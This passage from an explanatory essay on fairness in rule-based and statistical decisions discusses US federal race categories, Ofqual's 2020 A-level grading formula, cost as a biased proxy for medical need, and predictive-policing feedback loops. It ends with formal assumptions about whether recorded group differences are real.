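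Now suppose that only the strict assessor had penalised foreign surnames, by eight points. A guide based on the average would take four points off every applicant with a foreign surname, instead of eight points off half of them. A guide based on the generous assessor's treatment of surnames would take off nothing. So a uniform rule can remove one assessor's prejudice or apply it to every applicant with a foreign surname, depending on whose decisions its designers copied.

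### Why institutions give up their discretion

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that organisations adopt strict rules more often because outsiders distrust their judgement than because the rules work better. He describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Officials with a secure reputation can appeal to their experience, but those who face suspicious rivals, courts or legislators need a method that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

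One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. As other agencies, railways and power companies challenged its projects, the Corps developed increasingly detailed rules for weighing costs against benefits. French state engineers were at least as mathematical, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more discretion over how to use their calculations. British actuaries in the 1850s also resisted uniform formulas, telling a parliamentary committee that insurance companies needed an expert's judgement.

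Porter's argument explains why an institution might adopt a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is better than the judgement it replaces. It also doesn't fit cases such as Franglen's program, which nobody outside St George's had demanded.

### Race and ethnicity in American federal data

Jones, Jensen and colleagues at the Census Bureau point out in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that the US census has asked about race since 1790, but never in quite the same way twice. The 1930 census had a "Mexican" category, while the full census had no separate question about Hispanic origin until 1980. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, gave all federal agencies the same categories. OMB (2024) attributes this largely to the government's new duties to enforce civil rights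 laws. That fits Porter's account fairly well, since officials who accused an employer of discrimination needed figures that would survive a challenge.

The 1977 standard had four racial categories and a separate choice between Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin. People of mixed background went into the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). Somebody therefore had to judge how their community saw them. A 1997 revision gave preference to people's own answers and let them choose more than one race.

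The 2024 revision merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one that allows several answers. It also separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White", which had included Americans of Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin. Agencies must now collect more detailed origins by default, in a way that lets them be grouped into the same minimum categories everywhere.

The old questions worked badly for Hispanic respondents. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of them, over 23 million people, gave no race or were counted under "Some Other Race". In a 2015 test covering 1.2 million homes, the Census Bureau had found that far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race" when asked a combined question.

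Critics feared that Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and not be counted as black. The 2015 test found no significant fall in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. In separate interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only the Hispanic category on a combined form, although they had chosen both categories when researchers recruited them. The test is better evidence about national totals because it was much larger. The interviews suggest that some people's recorded race depends on how and when they are asked.

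It is also unclear who belongs in the new category. Some members of the public wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. In the 2015 test, which offered the category, 79 percent of Armenian respondents still chose White and 12.6 percent chose the new category. No Somali respondents did. OMB did not list these groups under the category and called for more research.

The main benefit of a shared standard is that agencies can combine their figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 black Americans and 520,000 white Americans in 2023, but black Americans die of it at a rate 21 percent higher. To calculate that difference, a statistician has to divide each group's deaths by its census population and adjust for age, because white Americans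 are older on average. The result is unreliable if death records and the census classify people by race differently.

Changing the categories makes comparisons over time harder. Moving Lebanese Americans out of "White" lowers the white total even if the population hasn't changed. Researchers can use the detailed answers to rebuild the old category, but they can't split up old records that have only the broad one. Before 2024, agencies that followed the standard all put Lebanese Americans in the white category. This made their records consistent, but it also made any disadvantage particular to Lebanese Americans hard to see in all of them.

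Better categories also leave the rest of a record unchanged. If police stop Hispanic drivers without good reason, a clearer question about ethnicity gives a more reliable count of those stops. A model trained on the records will still learn that police stop Hispanic drivers more often.

### The standard in late 2026

The government has been retreating from the 2024 standard, though it has not repealed it. OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard was still in effect and gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans for adopting it, and OMB (2026) extended the deadline to March 2027. Sources disagree about when agencies must comply fully. The Congressional Research Service gives March 2029, but TPM's *Trump Admin Slowrolls Census Effort To Accurately Count Non-White Americans* reports that OMB moved the date to September 2029. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician announced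 a review of the standard, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025).

In May 2026 the Census Bureau decided to keep the 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual survey, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026). In September it proposed new limits on demographic questions in the census itself, arguing that the count should be "colorblind" (Census Bureau, 2026). The plan would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census but not from the annual survey. In July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, voted to propose ending employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff. These reports cover about 50 million workers, according to *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026).

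Both plans were still proposals in mid-November. The administration has until April 1, 2027, to tell Congress which topics the 2030 census will cover, and Congress has the final authority, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

The administration calls racial categories "arbitrary" and says they encourage stereotyping. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, argues that finer categories produce more grievances and more race-based programmes. In *Race, Race, Go Away* (2026), the sociologist Paul Starr replies that the same administration is demanding extensive racial data from universities.

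The charge of arbitrariness has some merit, as the Armenian answers show, and OMB itself described the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" in 2024. But a boundary can be useful even if somebody had to choose it. Even people who want officials and employers to ignore race need some way to check whether they do. That is presumably why the administration wants the universities' figures, and it is a good reason to have the other figures too.

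### How the 2020 A-level calculation worked

The American standard fixes the categories and leaves the answers to individuals. In 2020 England used a uniform rule to produce the answers themselves. A levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, and university places depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. It asked for calculated grades whose overall distribution would resemble that of earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed the method, which worked roughly as follows for each subject in each school or college:

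1. Teachers estimated the grade that each student would most likely have got in the exam. They also ranked the students from strongest to weakest.
2. The exam board looked up the grades that the school's previous students had got in that subject, over up to three years.
3. It adjusted this distribution if the new students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
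4. It gave out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking.
5. In small classes, it gave weight to the teachers' grades. It used them alone for the very smallest, and mixed them with the calculation up to a size of about 15.

A final step adjusted grade boundaries to keep national standards in line. For the main calculation, the predicted share of students at each grade was

*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

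*C* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade. The other terms adjust for GCSEs: *q* is the share that the national pattern would predict from the new students' GCSE results, *p* is the equivalent for past students, and *r* is the proportion of new students whose GCSE results the board could find.

Here is the calculation for an invented class of 20, with GCSE results for everyone (so *r* is 1). A "U" is a fail.

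| Grade | Past results (*C*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | Predicted share | Calculated grades | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A | 10% | +5 | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 30% | +5 | 35% | 7 | 7 |
| C | 35% | −5 | 30% | 6 | 5 |
| D | 15% | −5 | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| U | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The teachers expected two students to get an A*, but both get an A because nobody at the school had got an A* before. They expected the student at the bottom of the ranking to get a D, but that student fails because some earlier students failed. In a class of this size, the calculation doesn't use the teachers' grades. A student's GCSE results affect only the class's grade distribution, so they can't move that student above a classmate in the ranking.

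### Ofqual's case for adjusting the grades

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) makes a serious case against accepting the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Ofqual had never seen such large rises in a single year. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although every year some students have a bad day.

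Ofqual was more concerned about differences between schools. It had no chance to train teachers to a common standard, and some schools were more optimistic than others. Without adjustment, a student with a cautious teacher could have lost a university place to an equally good student with a generous one. Ofqual relied on rankings because research suggests teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

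The evidence for the calculation was weaker. Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects it predicted more than 90 percent of students' grades to within one grade. That range can cover three of the seven possible results, and a single grade can decide whether someone gets into university. Teachers hadn't ranked the 2019 students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam results for the test. The real calculation had to rely on teachers' rankings, which were bound to contain mistakes.

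Ofqual also decided not to reflect improving trends in a school's results, because it thought doing so risked unfairness. Forecasting from a few years of results is unreliable, but the decision was hard on schools that had recently improved. The GCSE adjustment could account for stronger students, but not for better A-level teaching. An email released under freedom-of-information law (John Dickens, *Schools Week*, 2021) had warned that students "will be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

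Few outsiders could check the method in time. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual promised transparency but held back the precise details until results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered independent experts in the spring but objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign.

### Who lost and who gained

On August 13, students in England received A-level results that were lower than their teachers' grades in 39.1 percent of cases, usually by one grade, and higher in about 2 percent. Overall results still improved on 2019, with the share of entries at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points.

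Private schools gained most. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 at comprehensives (ordinary state secondary schools) and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. The exception for small classes probably explains much of this difference. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for it, since no model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students, and it applied to small classes in every school. But private schools tend to have smaller classes and to teach more subjects that few students take, so more of their students kept their teachers' optimistic grades, while the exception did little for large colleges.

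Ofqual's equality analysis found "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias". But in its figures, the share of the most disadvantaged students with a C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points between the teachers' grades and the calculated ones, compared with 8.3 points for the most advantaged. Ofqual said this was because teachers are usually more over-optimistic about disadvantaged students, so the calculation corrected their grades by more. The resulting gaps between groups were similar to those in earlier years.

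That is a reasonable answer if the earlier gaps were fair. If the exams or the schools had served disadvantaged students badly, a calculation that reproduced the old gaps would still have passed Ofqual's test. Ofqual's wording closely resembles the *British Medical Journal* editorial's remark that the St George's program was not introducing new bias. Both comparisons with the past could detect only bias added to what was already there. Ofqual's analysis also compared groups, so it couldn't resolve the complaint of a student who had lost a place because of results at the same school two years before.

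Students protested against the calculated grades, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme, and students had no straightforward way to appeal on the ground that they were better than their predecessors. On August 17, four days after the grades were issued, Ofqual and the government agreed to give students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). About 38 percent of entries received an A or A*, compared with 25 percent in 2019, so the inflation and inconsistency that Ofqual had feared largely occurred.

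Porter's argument fits the first half of this story, in which officials who couldn't trust thousands of separate judgements turned to a formula they could defend. The second half shows that people can come to distrust the formula more than individual judgement, particularly when they can see how it has affected someone they know.

### When a uniform rule is fairer

A uniform rule can reduce prejudice when it replaces someone's biased discretion with evidence about the individual. A large Florida school district, for example, relied mainly on teachers and parents to nominate children for its gifted programme, then began screening every child in the second grade without changing the standard for admission. *Universal Screening Increases the Representation of Low-Income and Minority Students in Gifted Education* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) found large increases in the shares of poor, black and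 Hispanic children admitted. Teachers and parents had been overlooking children who met the existing standard, and the screening test helped identify them, though it may have had biases of its own.

An A-level exam has the same advantage. A student at a school that has never had an A* can still write the answers that earn one. Ofqual's calculation kept the uniformity of the exam but replaced the evidence about each individual with the school's past grade distribution. This was useful for predicting how many A grades a school would get, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular student deserved one. The only information about that was a teacher's ranking, which could contain the teacher's prejudices, and the calculation could not move a student whom the teacher had unfairly put last.

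Collier's method of entering the same application twice also works for rules like this. If we change only the school's history in the invented class of 20, so that 10 percent of its past students got an A*, the top two students now each get an A*, although their work, teachers and classmates are the same as before.

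## Whether the label measures what matters

A rule can be applied uniformly and without mistakes and still measure the wrong thing. Ofqual's calculation was meant to grade students, but it partly measured their schools. Ability, illness and need are examples of what social scientists call constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so people infer them from things they can observe, such as exam answers, blood tests or hospital bills. A label is a measurement of this kind, and its users need to know how well it matches the construct.

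*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the quality of interest and how it is measured. Even height, which is easy to observe, can be measured badly. On dating websites, both sexes overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the heights on their profiles don't give a fair comparison of men and women.

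A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill rarely changes that fast, so the scores were probably unreliable. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, just as a ruler missing its first centimetre overstates every length by a centimetre.

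Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table shows how each applies when income is used to measure socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | What to check | Income as the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | A chief executive scores above a barista |
| Content | It covers the whole construct and nothing else | A wealthy artist with a small income scores too low |
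| Convergent | It agrees with other sound measures | It differs from an index that also counts wealth and education |
| Discriminant | It doesn't capture some other construct | A perfect correlation with sex would be suspicious |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that did not go into it | It gives some idea of what people buy |
| Hypothesis | It supports what researchers already believe | People on low incomes have worse health, but wealthy students are an exception |
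| Consequential | Its use has acceptable effects | Britain's benefits system counted two monthly wages as one month's income and cut people's payments |

The last aspect, consequences, is the most debatable. A measurement of someone's standing height can be accurate even if a designer uses it to build a kitchen counter that the person can't reach from a wheelchair. The designer's mistake was choosing that measure. But people often discover that they chose the wrong measure by seeing its bad consequences, so consequences are worth checking even for someone who doesn't consider them part of validity.

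### Cost as a measure of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Their records covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent for the programme and referred those above the 55th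 percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The hospital wanted to know who would benefit most from the programme, but the label was two steps removed from that. Benefit is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use future cost to measure need. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

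Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

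But their costs were nearly the same. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 over the next year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. This is because black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so the researchers suggest other barriers to care, including transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices.

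### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

This can happen even when the predictions contain no errors. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year on each condition a white patient has and $8,000 on each condition a black patient has. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give a score of $40,000 to a white patient with four conditions and to a black patient with five. If the programme takes everyone who scores $40,000 or more, it will exclude a black patient with four conditions, who scores $32,000.

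Predicting cost more accurately can't help this patient, because $32,000 is the correct prediction. Leaving race out of the data doesn't help much either, since the patient's past bills already reflect the lower spending. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. The real score was roughly calibrated for cost but poorly for illness. As long as hospitals spend less on equally ill black patients, a score can't be calibrated for both.

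Jacobs and Wallach think that tests of construct validity could have exposed the problem early. Cost fails the test of content because it reflects access to care as well as health, and it fails the test of prediction because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues instead that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a well-measured indicator of use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use but not of how much they need. The result of the check therefore depends on whether someone has first written down which of the two the hospital wants to know.

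### Replacing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way on the same patients' records. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Each row of the table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores from one model.

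| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of black patients among those selected. It also reduced the selected patients' share of all costs from 16.5 percent to 12.1 percent. A manager who only wanted to find the most expensive patients would keep the old label. But care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable cost may be the best label for a manager who wants to use them to save money.

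The best-known figure from the study is higher than any in the table. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. The figure fairly indicates how unequal the selection was, but hospitals shouldn't expect a new label to raise the share that far.

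Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

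Unlike changing individual labels or weights, this method changes the definition of the label, so somebody must find or collect a better variable for every patient. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* returned to the same case and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. A developer could therefore compare candidates before paying to collect one for everybody. Another follow-up, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), treated the original score as a prediction of illness and found errors among particular kinds of patients that offset one another, so an average for each race could miss them.

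### Arrests as a measure of crime

This problem is harder for police forces and courts, because they usually have no direct measure of who has committed a crime, as a blood test can provide for disease. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This counts people the police wrongly arrested and leaves out offenders they never caught.

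In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested how far police records differ from actual crime, using drug offences in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated users were spread fairly evenly across the city, roughly in line with population. Police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

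Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces. The algorithm uses the locations of crimes police recorded in the past to predict where crime will happen the next day. In the simulation, the extra patrols would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When they also assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the same places.

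The comparison has weaknesses. A national survey combined with local demographics can't detect a neighbourhood where drug use is unusually high for its kind of population, so the method makes the map look more even. That is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. Critics also objected that people take drugs away from home, and that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and didn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data did include reports without arrests, that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a survey existed to compare it with.

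The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders did their own study in Los Angeles and said that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It doesn't show that either sent patrols where the crime was, since analysts often work from the same records.

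### How patrol records reinforce themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with a mathematical model, an urn that holds one ball for every crime on record, coloured by district. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Districts with more crimes on record therefore get more patrols, which add more crimes to their records.

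Suppose a patrol finds a crime 30 percent of the time in district A and 20 percent in district B. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to send patrols in proportion to crime, so A should get 60 percent of them. In this example, the police start with the right proportions, 60 records from A and 40 from B, and make 100 patrols in each round.

In the first round, 60 patrols in A find 18 crimes and 40 patrols in B find 8. Crime is 1.5 times as common in A, but A gains 2.25 times as many records because it also had 1.5 times as many patrols, so the difference in crime is counted twice.

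The correction is to throw away some of the records from heavily patrolled places. If A gets 60 percent of the patrols, the police drop 60 percent of the crimes they discover there, and they drop 40 percent of those they discover in B. That leaves 7.2 new records from A and 4.8 from B, which is the right ratio of three to two. (These are averages, so they needn't be whole numbers.)

| After round | Uncorrected records, A and B | A's share of patrols | Corrected records, A and B | A's share of patrols |
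|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 78 and 48 | 61.9% | 67.2 and 44.8 | 60% |
| 2 | 96.6 and 55.6 | 63.5% | 74.4 and 49.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 115.6 and 62.9 | 64.8% | 81.6 and 54.4 | 60% |

Without the correction, A's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens however small the difference in crime is. If patrols find crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the second district's share still approaches 100 percent. The correction works because it makes new records from A proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*) × 30% and those from B proportional to (1 − *s*) × *s* × 20%, where *s* is A's share of patrols. The patrol shares cancel out of the ratio between the two, so it depends only on the crime rates.

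Past prejudice matters most when the districts have the same crime rate. Suppose that patrols find crime 25 percent of the time in both districts, but the police have 80 records from A and 20 from B because they used to patrol A more. The next 100 patrols, divided in the same proportion, will find 20 crimes in A and 5 in B, so on average the records stay at four to one and the police never learn that the districts are alike. With the correction, the police keep 4 of the new records from each district, and each district's share of the records slowly moves towards 50 percent.

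In a simulation with the Oakland data, the uncorrected model sent every patrol to the area with the most recorded crime. Based on estimated drug use, that area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols split between it and the second-ranked area. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. With the correction, the model settled close to the right share, and so did PredPol's algorithm, though less steadily.

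The correction accounts for where officers patrol, but not for differences in how they record crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols discover crime at its true rate, and acknowledge that their solution might fail otherwise. If districts A and B had equal crime, but officers recorded twice as much of what they saw in A as in B, two-thirds of patrols would still go to A after the correction.

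Real crime patterns also change, which can interrupt the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Racial disparities grew in most scenarios, but not when a shift in recorded crime moved police attention to other neighbourhoods.

Arrests do not always overstate offending by black people. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders for assault and robbery. One explanation they consider is that police put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are black. A correction that suits drug offences could therefore make assault data less accurate.

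### Keeping a bad label but using less data

When no better label is available, giving the model fewer features can help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The person living there is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood otherwise has little to do with offending, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

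They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted cost, one from all 150 available features and the other from only the 128 that described patients' current health. At every programme size, the second model selected more black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. For crime, however, they had to simulate who reoffended, so whether to leave out neighbourhood depends on an assumption that arrest records can't confirm.

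### Checking one imperfect measure against another

The label used to show the health score's bias has a similar weakness. It counts only diagnosed conditions, and people who struggle to get treatment may also struggle to get a diagnosis. If black patients' conditions went undiagnosed more often, the real gap in illness was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much diagnoses can miss. They used UK Biobank, a research project that tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. Among 186,449 participants, 19 percent of those with a result in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32 percent for chronic kidney disease and 62 percent for anaemia. Some of these gaps may exist because a doctor judged that a borderline result didn't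 need a diagnosis.

Disadvantaged groups were sometimes more likely to have a condition recorded. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have it recorded within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived fifth.

Jeong and colleagues also trained models to choose the 10 percent of undiagnosed people whom doctors should test first. Models that learned from recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer cases than models that learned from blood test results. But HbA1c, the blood measure for diabetes, can be higher in South Asian and black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. The model that learned from it selected 74 percent of the undiagnosed non-white participants, and only about 3 percent of those it selected had a result in the diabetic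 range. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, also vary in accuracy between racial groups, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes.

So researchers may never find an untainted measure, as one would expect if people construct every ground truth, as Högberg and colleagues maintain. Some measures are still better than others, and researchers can rank them against evidence that doesn't share their main fault. UK Biobank's blood tests have errors, but they are a good check on diagnoses because getting a test didn't depend on seeing a doctor. The Oakland survey probably missed some drug users, but people have more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a health researcher.

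Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they are accurate if they share the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores that use arrests, which would give false reassurance. The evidence against the health score was stronger because diagnoses, blood pressure and several laboratory tests all gave the same result. Any one of them might be wrong about black patients, but they are much less likely to all be wrong in the same direction.

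Whether diagnoses rank models correctly can also depend on the condition. Jeong and colleagues found that later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for blood results in evaluating models for diabetes, which doctors usually record quickly. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had low haemoglobin. Blood results from a random tenth of the training participants were enough to train models directly or to correct models that had learned from diagnoses, although direct training worked better for anaemia.

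Measures can be ranked this way only after people have agreed on the construct. Blood tests can show whether diagnoses or costs better indicate illness, but the hospital originally wanted to know who would benefit from extra care, and the sickest patients may not be the ones who would benefit most. Finding out who would benefit would take an experiment that gave extra care to some eligible patients at random and compared their health with that of the others.

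## Whether recorded differences between groups are real

UK Biobank's blood tests let researchers check what doctors had recorded. Most datasets have no second measure like that. If the records show that one group of applicants is suitable less often than another, someone has to decide how much of the gap is real and how much arose in the recording, often relying on little more than an assumption.

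### Three spaces and two assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe a decision by placing the same people in three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as a college applicant's grit, or perseverance. The observed space holds the available measures of those qualities, such as answers to a questionnaire. The decision space holds the results, such as who gets in. Two applicants with equal grit are close together in the construct space, but they may be far apart in the observed space if one of them answers questionnaires more modestly.

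On this account, a process is fair if people who are close together in the construct space are also close together in the decision space. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that a process is fair needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues identify two assumptions that researchers commonly make, often without saying so.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that distances in the observed space are almost the same as distances in the construct space. A college that makes this assumption believes that differences in applicants' school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, match differences in their abilities, apart from small errors.

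"We're all equal" is the assumption that every group has almost the same distribution of the quality in the construct space, although individuals within each group differ. Any large gap between groups in the records must then come from how the quality was measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that the SAT's verbal questions worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

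Both assumptions are true if the groups are equal and the measurements are good, and both are false if there is a real gap that the records exaggerate. But they support different methods. If what you see is what you get, a college can guarantee fairness by treating applicants with similar records alike, while forcing equal results on the groups would treat some similar applicants differently. If all groups are equal and the records are biased, giving each group the same distribution of results prevents discrimination, while following the records carries their bias into the decisions. Friedler and colleagues prove versions of both guarantees and show that neither method is safe under the other assumption.

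They also prove that a yes-or-no decision can never be perfectly fair in their sense, because somewhere near the cut-off, two almost identical people will get opposite answers.

### Equal in fact, or equal for the purpose

"We're all equal" can also be a moral judgement. An admissions office may accept that applicants from poor schools know less mathematics at 18, but think the difference should not count because the applicants could not choose their schools. It then treats the groups as if they were equal. The calculations are the same as before, but no measurement can refute this version of the assumption.

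Whether a gap is real can also depend on which quality the data are meant to capture. Groups might differ in what they know at 18 and still have had the same potential at birth. The economist John Roemer, whom Friedler and colleagues discuss, suggests that such disagreements are partly about the age at which society should stop making up for unequal circumstances and start holding individuals responsible for their own efforts.

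*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike can express the same moral concerns, and are not rival principles. They seem to conflict, it argues, when people don't state what a decision is for and where the unfairness came from. If an employer interviews a woman ahead of a man with slightly better marks, the man may feel that the employer has treated similar people differently. But if past assessors marked women down, the marks were never an accurate measure of how similar the two candidates were.

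### A simpler version

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) restate the assumptions without using distances. Let *Y′* be the truth about a person, *Y* the recorded label and *Ŷ* the model's prediction. "What you see is what you get" becomes *Y′* = *Y* for everyone. "We're all equal" becomes the claim that *Y′* is statistically independent of group. For a yes-or-no quality, this means that both groups have the same true base rate.

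They then define one kind of discrimination, disparity amplification. A model amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap between their true base rates:

|P(*Ŷ* = 1 in A) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 in B)| > |P(*Y′* = 1 in A) − P(*Y′* = 1 in B)|.

"Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews" argues that a good test of fairness should fail every model that amplifies disparity and pass every model that predicts the truth perfectly. Statistical parity (equal selection rates) meets both requirements if all groups are equal, and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates) meets them if the labels are accurate.

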